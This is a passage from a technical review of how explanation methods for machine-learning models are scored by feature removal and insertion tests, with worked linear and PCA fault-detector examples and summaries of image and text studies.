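Suppose the tester "removes" a variable by adding random noise $\xi$ to it. Then $z_i = x_i + \xi$ and $c_i = -w_i \xi$. The value $x_i$ no longer matters, and the best ranking depends only on the weights, which a saliency map shows. Picard and colleagues use noise between 0 and 1 and conclude that the largest weight should come first, but they seem to have reversed the direction in their proof. Such noise raises each value by 0.5 on average, so changing a variable with a large positive weight raises the output, and DEL is lowest when the smallest weight comes first. The saliency map's order is best if the noise lowers values on average. If the noise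 averages zero, every ranking has the same expected DEL.

As an example, take $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (4, 1), where the output is 6. Gradient times input gives (4, 2) and ranks variable 1 first. The saliency map gives (1, 2) and ranks variable 2 first. Here are their DEL scores, with outputs divided by 6:

| Replacement | $c_1$, $c_2$ | Variable 1 first | Variable 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
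| Zero | 4, 2 | **0.42** | 0.58 |
| Noise that lowers values by 1 on average | 1, 2 | 0.79 | **0.71** |
| Noise that raises values by 0.5 on average | −0.5, −1 | **1.10** | 1.15 |
| Normal sample (3.5, 0) | 0.5, 2 | 0.85 | **0.73** |

In the last row, IG with the normal sample as its baseline gives (0.5, 2) and gets the best possible score, while IG with a zero baseline ranks variable 1 first and scores worse. An explainer has an advantage when its baseline is also the test's replacement value. IG has this advantage in the ABIGX experiments, which use the normal sample for both. But the models there are neural networks, so the linear result doesn't guarantee that IG gets the best score. ABIGX scored better than IG on both tests in all three experiments.

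### Eleven replacements for one image classifier

Picard and colleagues then looked for the same effect in ResNet50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They compared more than 15 explainers under 11 replacement schemes. Some set pixels to a constant (zero, the mean or the median), and others added noise, averaged or shuffled neighboring pixels, or kept only some of the image's frequencies.

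The ranking of the explainers by deletion score, computed on more than 2,000 photographs, changed considerably from one replacement scheme to the next. Results were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. The ranking by insertion score, tested with 14,000 explanations, hardly changed.

Picard and colleagues think insertion's stability has a bad cause. They measured how far each altered picture was from the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. A large distance means the picture is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from such pictures, while most of the deletion score came from pictures that still resembled the training data. They suggest that the explainers that score best on insertion are those that get the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps,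 whatever the replacement value.

Part of this contrast comes from the design of the tests. With a good explanation, the output in ADD rises while most of the picture is still replacement, so much of the score comes from heavily altered pictures. In DEL, the output is high only near the start, when the picture is almost intact. But the DEL score is low because the output then stays near zero on heavily altered pictures, which add almost nothing to the area. DEL therefore probably depends on out-of-distribution inputs more than their share of the area suggests.

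### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

The worry that removing a feature makes the input unusual is called the out-of-distribution objection. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, so the original network's accuracy fell mostly because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

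*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from deletion tests that replace pixels with zeros or random noise. It attributes the drop in the model's output to both the lost information and the isolation of the remaining pixels.

People are poor judges of which altered pictures will be unfamiliar to a network. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, replaced parts of photographs with patches of uniform colour and tested two ResNet50 networks with the same architecture. One network's confidence in the right class fell quickly, while the other's stayed high even when the patches covered much of the picture, apparently because the variations in its training pictures had trained it to ignore blank areas.

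A good replacement should remove information while keeping the input close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by how much the network's raw class scores shrank as they replaced more of the picture, and the second by the distance to the nearest training picture. Among the existing schemes, those that removed more information also moved the pictures further from the training data. With most schemes, the network still confidently predicted some class even after the whole picture had been replaced.

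Realistic inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap to match its surroundings. This keeps the image similar to those the classifier was trained on, but may restore the deleted information. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow, an accurate explanation ranks the snow highest, so DEL removes it first. The inpainting model then fills the gap with new snow, the classifier's output for "husky" stays high, and the explanation gets a poor DEL score even though it is accurate.

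Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement picture for each model. They search for a picture that produces only zeros in the layer just before the class scores, so that nothing from the picture affects the decision. To keep it reasonably natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set and adjust only the phases, which control how the frequencies line up. The resulting pictures look very different for different networks. These pictures remove information more efficiently than existing schemes while staying closer to the training data.

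Finding the replacement picture requires access to the network's internals and a separate search for each model, and the search may not find the best picture. The complete replacement picture produces the zeros, but a mixture of that picture and a photograph may still activate the network in odd ways. Because Picard and colleagues judge the replacement by the two properties they designed it for, the better trade-off is only indirect evidence that it ranks explainers more accurately.

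### Normal samples and broken correlations

In fault diagnosis, taking the replacement values from a normal sample may not fully avoid these problems. The normal sample is a real record that the detector accepts, but most steps of ADD and DEL use a mixture of it and the fault record, and a mixture of two real records may be unrealistic.

Suppose two sensors normally give the same reading and a PCA detector has learned this. It rebuilds both readings as their average, so

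$$SPE = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}$$

The fault sample (3, 2) has an SPE of 0.5, and the normal sample (0, 0) has an SPE of 0. Replacing $x_1$ gives the mixture (0, 2), whose SPE is 2, while replacing $x_2$ gives (3, 0), whose SPE is 4.5. As in the earlier three-sensor example, the first replacement is meant to remove the fault but breaks a correlation, so the detector rates the record as more faulty. These figures were calculated from the SPE formula and are not a published result.

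Other normal samples can change the winner. The readings (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all have an SPE of 0, and could come from the same plant running at three different loads:

| Normal sample | SPE after replacing only $x_1$ | SPE after replacing only $x_2$ | DEL, sensor 1 first | DEL, sensor 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 4.5 | **1.13** | 2.38 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | **0.13** | 0.38 |
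| (3, 3) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | **0.13** |

The detector treats the two sensors symmetrically, and a contribution plot gives each of them 0.25, so the detector gives no reason to rank either one first. The DEL scores, computed here from the SPE without rescaling, still differ between the two rankings. Ranking sensor 1 first scores better with two of the three normal samples as the replacement, and ranking sensor 2 first scores better with the third.

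Zhuo and colleagues do not say how they choose the normal sample for ADD and DEL, although in one place they describe IG's baseline as a random normal sample. Averaging the scores over many normal samples would make the result depend less on which sample is chosen, but the mixtures would still break correlations between features.

The same thing happens with images. Blücher and colleagues filled the removed areas with patches from random training photographs. Each patch was natural on its own, but the network's confidence fell steeply. They attributed the drop to the contradiction between the patches and the rest of the picture.

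One alternative is to choose a replacement that fits the readings still in place, as Mishra and colleagues do in their explainer for the water-treatment data. In the two-sensor example, $x_1$ would become 2 to match $x_2$, or $x_2$ would become 3 to match $x_1$. Either change brings the SPE to 0, so the sensors tie, which is consistent with the detector. The drawback, as in the husky example, is that if $x_2$ is the broken sensor and the ranking replaces $x_1$ first, the new value of $x_1$ matches the wrong reading.

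For a PCA detector, there is also a replacement that can't cause the SPE to overshoot, namely the detector's own rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$. PCA rebuilds a record by projection, and projecting a vector never makes it longer. It follows that

$$SPE(\text{mixture}) \le \sum_{i \text{ not replaced}} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

so no mixture can have a higher SPE than the original fault record. In the example, the rebuilt record is (2.5, 2.5), and replacing either reading lowers the SPE from 0.5 to 0.125. But Zhuo and colleagues prove that ABIGX uses this same record as its baseline for a PCA detector, at least in the version of ABIGX that reproduces contribution plots. A test with these replacement values would thus share its baseline with one of the explainers under comparison. The guarantee also fails for autoencoders, which don't rebuild records by projection.

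### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues respond to the out-of-distribution objection by training a new model on the altered data. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed percentage of the pixels, highest attribution first, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
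4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A large drop counts in the explainer's favour.

They repeated this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs. That required 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks for each condition. The saliency map, IG and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat it. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of many noisy attributions, and VarGrad takes the variance of those attributions.

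The computation ROAR needs is one drawback, but a more serious one is that it scores the retrained model instead of the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the removed pixels were uninformative. For example, if a fault classifier recognises Fault 6 from the flow alone, a retrained classifier can switch to the valve when the flow is missing. Accuracy then stays high, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the flow gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features at several levels, so that accuracy eventually drops when the last redundant feature is removed.

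Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows how far the two standards can diverge. They generated 16 inputs, four of which carried a signal, and added a shared disturbance to all 16. They then removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treat as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone. However, a linear model fitted to such data generally gives the 12 inputs non-zero weights because it can use them to cancel the disturbance, which makes them suppressor variables like those in the tests by Wilming and colleagues. So at least part of the fall without retraining was evidence about what the original model used, and ROAR discarded it.

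### Information in the shape of the gap

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with retraining. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation scores badly.

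Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered picture. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third offsets more of it the harder the mask is to infer from the altered picture. If the removed pixels all have a distinctive colour, the mask can be reconstructed from the picture, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the mask's information.

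Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours by solving a system of linear equations, then adds a little noise so that the gap is hard to see. With this replacement, they found that skipping the retraining did not change the results significantly. The resulting test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), scores the original model and takes up to 99% less computation than ROAR. Its results also agreed more closely between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

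ROAD relies on pixels resembling their neighbours, but a plant's sensors have no comparable grid. The nearest equivalent would be predicting a missing reading from correlated sensors, which again risks restoring part of the fault.

ROAR and ROAD also seem to give blurry maps better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed existing attributions without using the model or the picture, so the smoothing could not add any information about the model. Gaussian smoothing nevertheless improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD. Replacing each value with the highest one nearby improved it in 74 comparisons on ROAR and 76 on ROAD.

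The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had an accuracy of 0.71 after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 0.28 after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. When the gaps are scattered, the network can still use the pixels around them, but smoothing an attribution map joins the gaps into solid patches. An explainer can therefore get a better ROAR or ROAD score just by producing smoother maps.

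### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues keep the original model and change how the scores are combined. They tested 40 setups on 100 ImageNet photographs, with five replacement schemes, four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most important patches first, as in DEL, produced 17 different rankings of the explainers. Removing the least important first, which traces the ADD curve backwards, produced 23. Even the order of three common explainers could reverse, as the following rankings from best to worst show:

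| Replacement | DEL | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training photographs | IG, LRP, saliency map | LRP, saliency map, IG |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency map, IG | IG, LRP, saliency map |

IG ranks first on DEL and last on ADD when the replacement values are patches from training photographs, but inpainting reverses both rankings.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the chance level. Suppose a random ranking has an average area of 0.1 because the replacement is harsh and the output collapses early. An explainer can then beat chance by at most 0.1 on DEL but by up to 0.9 on ADD. With a mild replacement and a chance level of 0.9, the limits are 0.9 on DEL and 0.1 on ADD. In their experiments, the type of replacement affected the chance level more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of network.

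Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is ADD − DEL with the same replacement in both tests. Its chance level is zero, and its maximum is 1 however harsh the replacement. SRG reduced the number of different rankings from at least 17 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked explainers. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 setups was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the part based on DEL and 0.0128 for the part based on ADD.

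They also used SRG to estimate how much an explainer gains by using the same replacement as the test. Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same replacement and 0.40 with the least favourable mismatch. LRP, the best explainer that didn't rely on removing patches, scored 0.35, so the gain didn't change the winner in this case.

Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 explainers and 10 replacement schemes and found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from the earlier study's result to that study's replacement schemes, none of which removed information as thoroughly as some of their own.

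Subtracting DEL from ADD doesn't remove all of the replacement value's influence, as the linear model shows. ADD + DEL is constant there, so ADD − DEL always ranks explainers in the same order as DEL alone, and the winner in the two-variable example still changes when the replacement is noise instead of zero. SRG corrects for the room that a replacement leaves above or below chance, but the replacement still determines how much each variable contributes.

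### Changing every pixel slightly

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) avoid large changes to the image. They change every pixel by one unit on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, in the direction that the gradient indicates will hurt the prediction. People can't see this weak adversarial attack, but it often changes the network's answer. The test then undoes the changes in order of attribution and measures the area under the curve of the network's output as it recovers, so a higher score is better.

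This method was tested with 14 explainers on 15 combinations of data set and network, with a random map and an edge detector as controls. The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 cases. On ordinary deletion with zeros, the random map came last in only two cases, and its average score of 0.302 was better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The curves were also smoother, with the output rising or staying level at 97% of the steps. In ordinary deletion, the output moved in the expected direction at only 65% of the steps.

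These results show that the test can identify a useless map, but they do not show that it compares the real explainers fairly. To a first approximation, changing a pixel by one unit in the harmful direction lowers the output in proportion to the size of the gradient at that pixel. By the same argument as for the linear model, the best ranking orders the pixels by gradient size, as a saliency map does. SmoothGrad (0.562) and the saliency map (0.544) scored highest, ahead of IG (0.488) and Grad-CAM (0.477). The top two may be the best explainers, but the test may also favour explainers that report the gradient, because it uses the gradient to change the pixels.

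A tiny change also differs from removal in that it shows only how the model responds near the input's current value. It would miss the importance of the input in the earlier model $1 - e^{-5x}$, whose curve is almost flat at $x = 1$. A plant fault can move a sensor far from its normal reading, and a one-unit change gives little information about the effect of such a shift.

Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped the deletion test early, once half the pixels were black. The altered images were still tens of thousands of units from the originals, on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of about 250. They also tried a test that stays within about 250 units of the original image. It treats the attribution as a linear model and checks how well that model predicts the network's output for nearby images, relative to how much the output changes.

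### Teaching the model to handle gaps

The remaining approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs before the test. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) does this by continuing to train an existing model on inputs with random gaps. The gaps don't depend on any explainer, so the model can't learn to infer the class from the shape of an explanation. The same model can also score every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new models for each one.

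The test also removes no more of the input at a time than was missing in training. If the model trained with up to 10% of its inputs missing, the test would remove at most three of a plant's 33 sensors. It chooses the features at random from those the explanation ranks highest. The score is the loss of accuracy, averaged over many random choices. A companion score measures the loss from removing features from the rest of the input, which should be small if the explanation is good.

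Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of randomness to an explainer, so they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier removal tests did. Ordinary removal sometimes gave completely random explanations better scores than ones that matched the ground truth.

F-Fidelity still scores a modified model. It requires much less training than starting from scratch, but teaching a model to handle missing inputs may encourage it to rely on several redundant inputs rather than one. An explanation that correctly showed the original model's dependence on one sensor could then score lower.

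*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes this mismatch by using the same modified model for both the real task and the deletion test. It trains RoBERTa, a language model, to handle masked words during its normal training. Performance did not decrease on any of 16 data sets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked text had become in-distribution. This works only for someone willing to retrain the model before using it. An engineer with a fault detector already in service would have to replace the detector and derive a new control limit before the scores applied.

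## Can an explanation earn a good ADD or DEL score for the wrong reason?

If ADD and DEL measure how good an explanation is, the direct way to explain a prediction is to search for the feature ranking with the best score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why researchers instead design explainers on some other principle and then score them.

Searching for an explanation that scores well might be too hard or, more worryingly, might succeed by exploiting quirks of the score or the model. Zhou and Shah tested for both problems on short texts and found little evidence of either, but a later attempt on images encountered the second.

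### Searching for the best ranking

Zhou and Shah call a score solvable if one can search for the attribution that maximises it. Some explainers maximise a score without searching. For example, occlusion removes one feature at a time and uses the drop in output as that feature's attribution. One published score is the rank correlation between the attributions and those same drops, so occlusion always gets a perfect 1.

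Infidelity, a score that Sarpong and Commey include in their taxonomy, even has a formula for the winner. The tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the actual fall in output with $I^\top \phi$, the fall that the attribution $\phi$ predicts. The average squared error is lowest at

$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\right]$$

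provided the inverse exists. Anyone who fully trusts infidelity has no reason to use any other explainer.

ADD and DEL have no such formula for a general model. Zhou and Shah's target was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every step from the full sentence to the empty one. The original prediction cancels in the subtraction, leaving $(\text{ADD} - \text{DEL}) \times L/(L+1)$ for a sentence of $L$ words. The factor $L/(L+1)$ appears because they average the points on each curve, as in AOPC.

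A sentence of 19 words has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, far too many to try. But each step of the score depends only on which words have already been ranked, so a partial ranking has a partial score. This makes a beam search possible:

1. Try every word in first place and compute the partial score.
2. Keep the best $B$ partial rankings, which form the beam.
3. Extend each of them with every word it does not yet contain, and update the partial scores.
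4. Keep the best $B$ again, and repeat until the rankings are complete.
5. Take the best ranking and turn it into numbers from $L$ down to 1. Then shift them all by a constant so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction get negative values.

A beam of one can miss the best ranking. Suppose variable 1 adds 0.3 to a model's output, while variables 2 and 3 add 0.7 only when both are present. Searching for the highest ADD gives:

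| Beam size | Kept after one step | Kept after two steps | Final ranking | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | (1) and (2) | (2, 3) and (1, 2) | 2, 3, 1 | 0.40 |

With a beam of one, the search keeps only variable 1 because it improves the score immediately. A second place in the beam lets the search keep variable 2 as well, and then add variable 3 to it.

### The searched explanation on film reviews

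Zhou and Shah tried this on a RoBERTa model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences averaged 19 words, and the beam size was 100.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) | Words removed before the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 28.1% |
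| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 36.1% |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 40.6% |
| Saliency map | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 54.5% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 72.3% |

The search wasn't too hard. Even with a beam of one it scored 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

As expected, the searched explanation has the best difference, because the search optimized for it. The last column is a little more informative because the search did not optimize for it, although it comes from the same deletion sequence. On two scores that remove single words, the searched explanation was competitive but not best. Removing its top word flipped the label 25.0% of the time, against 26.4% for occlusion.

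Zhou and Shah also looked for signs that the search had exploited the model. A word might rank high because removing it disrupts one fragment of the sentence, even though it hardly matters in any other. Such a ranking should be fragile, so they added random noise to the ranks and scored the shuffled versions. The searched explanation's scores dropped slightly more than the others' on comprehensiveness and on the number of words needed to flip the label, but it was still ahead on both at the highest noise level, when many words had changed places.

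In their last check, they randomised the labels, as in the bird and beer-review tests described earlier, and then planted words that revealed the new label. They scored the explanations by relevance rank accuracy, with the planted words as the known cause.

| Planted text | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| One sentence, positive class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
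| One sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The search does best when only one class has a planted sentence, because deleting that sentence makes a positive input resemble a negative one. This advantage disappears when both classes have planted text, since deletion then never produces an example of the other class.

Zhou and Shah concluded that people should use the searched explanation, and the case for doing so is fairly good for this model and these sentences. But all their checks use only the input words and the output predictions, so they would not detect if the model reached the same prediction by a different internal route.

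### Searching over pixels

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, carried out the equivalent search for images and then looked inside the network. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), aims only at insertion. It learns five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. Each mask $\alpha$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and produces the blend

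$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha) R$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $R$ is the replacement. Starting with the 10% mask, EQO follows the gradient for 100 steps to raise the raw score of the predicted class, with a penalty if the mask keeps more or less than its quota. Each larger mask must contain the smaller ones. The average of the five masks is the attribution.

Zhang and McMillan then scored the attributions with the ordinary tests, in which every pixel is either original or replaced. These are results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network:

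| Explainer | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

(Extremal Perturbation also optimises a mask for each picture, but it requires the mask to be smooth.)

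EQO has by far the best insertion scores but the worst deletion scores of all the methods in the comparison. That mismatch might make a reader suspicious, but reporting only insertion minus deletion would hide it, because EQO still comes first, with 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50, compared with 0.351 and 0.424 for Grad-CAM.

The maps look wrong because EQO scatters its attribution in tiny fragments. On average, the largest connected piece of the top 20% of pixels contains only 2.4% of those pixels.

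### Checking the route inside the network

Each channel in a convolutional network responds to a particular kind of pattern. Zhang and McMillan searched the last block before the classification layers for the channels behind the original prediction. They switched off the channel whose removal lowered the predicted probability most, then the next, and so on until the probability had halved.

They repeated the insertion test with these channels still off and divided the new insertion score by the old one to get $\rho$. An explanation that restores the prediction by the original route should lose much of its score.

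EQO kept 79% of its score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while other published explainers kept between 34% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels left every method with about 99% or more of its score, so the losses came from the choice of channels rather than their number. The gap between EQO and the other methods also stayed large when Zhang and McMillan changed the layer or the stopping point on VGG16.

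They call this pathway rerouting, which means that the network gets the right answer on the partly restored picture by using features it didn't need for the original. Rerouting may not always be a fault in the explanation, because a network can have two good ways to recognise a dog, and an explanation that found the second would still highlight the dog.

A second test makes that charitable reading hard to defend for EQO. Zhang and McMillan gave EQO an all-black image, which contains no object, and used it to try to produce each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. It succeeded in 94.7% of cases on VGG16, 97.1% on ResNet50, and at least 92.8% on each of the six networks they tried.

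The blend formula makes this possible. In this test, the replacement was the value that the networks' standard preprocessing maps to zero. That value is roughly the average colour of the training photographs, not black, so the mask can create a pattern by mixing black and that colour in different proportions at each pixel. EQO produces a pattern that the network recognises, much as an adversarial attack would.

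### A repair and its limits

Zhang and McMillan's fix, ClipGrad, restricts the search without changing the network. At each step, it compares the network's internal activations with their values on the original picture. If the gradient would push an activation further from its original value, ClipGrad sets that entry of the gradient to zero. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original picture from switching on.

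| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 $\rho$ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 $\rho$ | Black-image success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 | 94.7–97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

The repaired versions still scored higher than Grad-CAM on insertion. On VGG16, the strict version's insertion area was 0.217 lower than EQO's, which roughly indicates how much of EQO's score depended on departing from the original computation.

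No single check detects every failure. A third version of ClipGrad, which only prevents activations from falling further below their original values, has an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16. But it turned the black image into the requested class 95.2% of the time.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ can be used to rank methods but not to certify one, because every step of an insertion test changes the network's internal state and there is no threshold beyond which the change becomes illegitimate. Setting channels to zero may also create unnatural states. On a vision transformer, where they removed image patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 and 0.462 of two ordinary explainers. They also note that replacements closer to the training data might limit rerouting, and that all their experiments concern image classification.

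EQO maximizes the raw class score, and a very high raw score can fall a long way before the softmax probability changes much. Some of EQO's resistance to losing channels could therefore come from excess confidence rather than a different route, though the black-image result does not depend on this.

### Explainers trained on the scores

Other researchers now openly use insertion and deletion as training objectives. They train a second network to produce attributions that score well, so they can explain each new picture very quickly, without a separate search.

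*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called AHA. Because sorting has no useful gradient, AHA replaces the hard ranking with a soft one, in which each region belongs partly to several neighbouring ranks. The training loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area.

AHA is designed to avoid the kind of problem that Zhang and McMillan found, because optimising individual pixels could exploit fine-grained artifacts. During training, it ranks square regions instead, on grids that vary from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 and shift at random. It also penalises isolated peaks.

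Schinagl and colleagues scored AHA on tests it had not been trained on to see whether the benefit carried over. The table shows results for a vision transformer on 5,000 photographs. MDA, a competing method, optimises its explanation for each picture separately, and TIS explains a prediction by removing random sets of image patches. Each entry is the score on the half of a test that keeps important features minus the score on the removal half.

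| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion − deletion (AHA's target) | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| MAS, which also checks sizes | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| ROAD, which hides the gaps | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |

AHA leads TIS by 0.15 on the target and by 0.01 on ROAD. The scales differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but much of AHA's advantage seems specific to the target. TIS did better than AHA on another test, which dims the picture in proportion to the attribution. The class score fell by an average of 11.2% with TIS and 15.9% with AHA. When the attributions were compared with outlines of the objects, AHA came close to MDA and beat TIS.

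Another risk is that an explanation can miss a change in the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier with a white circle on every picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on such pictures rose to 100%. AHA, trained on the old classifier, kept highlighting the usual features of the class because its network receives only the picture and the class, and nothing from the classifier. The attribution moved to the circle only after a few extra gradient steps through the new classifier.

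Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) take a similar approach with their explainer Ra-NEM in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The insertion area is the average output over all numbers $k$ of restored pixels, so at each training step they draw a random $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels, replace the rest, and reward the explainer if the model still predicts the original class. The masks are binary, and the replacement is a blur, zeros or noise, chosen at random.

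Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best set of features at every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that each one contains all the smaller ones. The three-variable example above breaks this condition because the best single variable is 1, but the best pair is 2 and 3. They concede that the condition is probably unrealistic for many models, though Ra-NEM can run without it.

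Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion across four networks, while RISE averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE, so training on a score does not guarantee the best result on it. Møller and colleagues think the reason is that Ra-NEM predicts each attribution without testing it on the image.

Ra-NEM also had the best average result on a test of stability under small changes to the input. Its attributions changed almost completely when the testers scrambled the model's weights, as they should. But Ra-NEM works from the model's internal representations, so scrambling the weights would change its attributions whether or not they were faithful. On ResNet50, removing 16.8% of the picture in Ra-NEM's order changed the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. That result is encouraging, but the measure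 is close to Ra-NEM's training target because it is nearly a point on the deletion curve.

Neither explainer's published scores include a test like $\rho$ or the black image. Region-based training and varied replacements probably make rerouting harder, but good results on other removal tests can't rule out rerouting.

### Words, pixels and sensors

The outcomes probably differ because words are discrete. A sentence of 19 words has about half a million subsets, and each contains only words from the original sentence. A mask on a 224 × 224 image can be set separately at more than 50,000 pixels, which is enough to draw shapes.

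The continuous values in EQO's masks explain a good deal, but not everything. EQO's insertion scores come from the ordinary test, which uses whole pixels, so its masks still scored well after being converted to a ranking. The continuous values seem mainly to help the search. When Zhang and McMillan forced whole pixels during the search itself, with ClipGrad on, the insertion score fell from 0.512 to 0.128.

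The freedom to arrange tiny pieces probably matters more. Extremal Perturbation also uses soft masks, but they have to be smooth, and its $\rho$ on VGG16 is an ordinary 0.368. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the sentence case by dividing a picture into about 49 regions and ranking them with a greedy search. Its objective rewards regions that preserve the model's internal representation of the picture when shown alone and disrupt it when removed. The method improved insertion by 36.3% and deletion by 39.6% on average, with far less freedom to arrange pieces into a pattern.

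The two studies also had different search targets, since Zhou and Shah's included deletion, which EQO ignored. Nobody switched off parts of RoBERTa to see whether the searched explanations depended on the original route, so their clean result comes from weaker tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives another reason not to treat text as safe. It reports that simple methods reached much better, and sometimes near-optimal, scores on benchmarks for highlighted words without making the highlights more faithful.

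A plant has few sensors, and ADD and DEL swap whole readings, so one might expect it to behave like the sentence. But a detector can reward the wrong ranking with only three sensors. Take the earlier detector that expects readings in the proportion 6:3:2, and suppose the third sensor reads 1 instead of 2. The fault record is (6, 3, 1) and the normal sample is (0, 0, 0). Working out the SPE of every mixture gives these scores, without rescaling:

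| Ranking | SPE during ADD | ADD | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (contribution plot) | 0, 0.92, 7.53, 0.92 | 2.97 | 3.83 |
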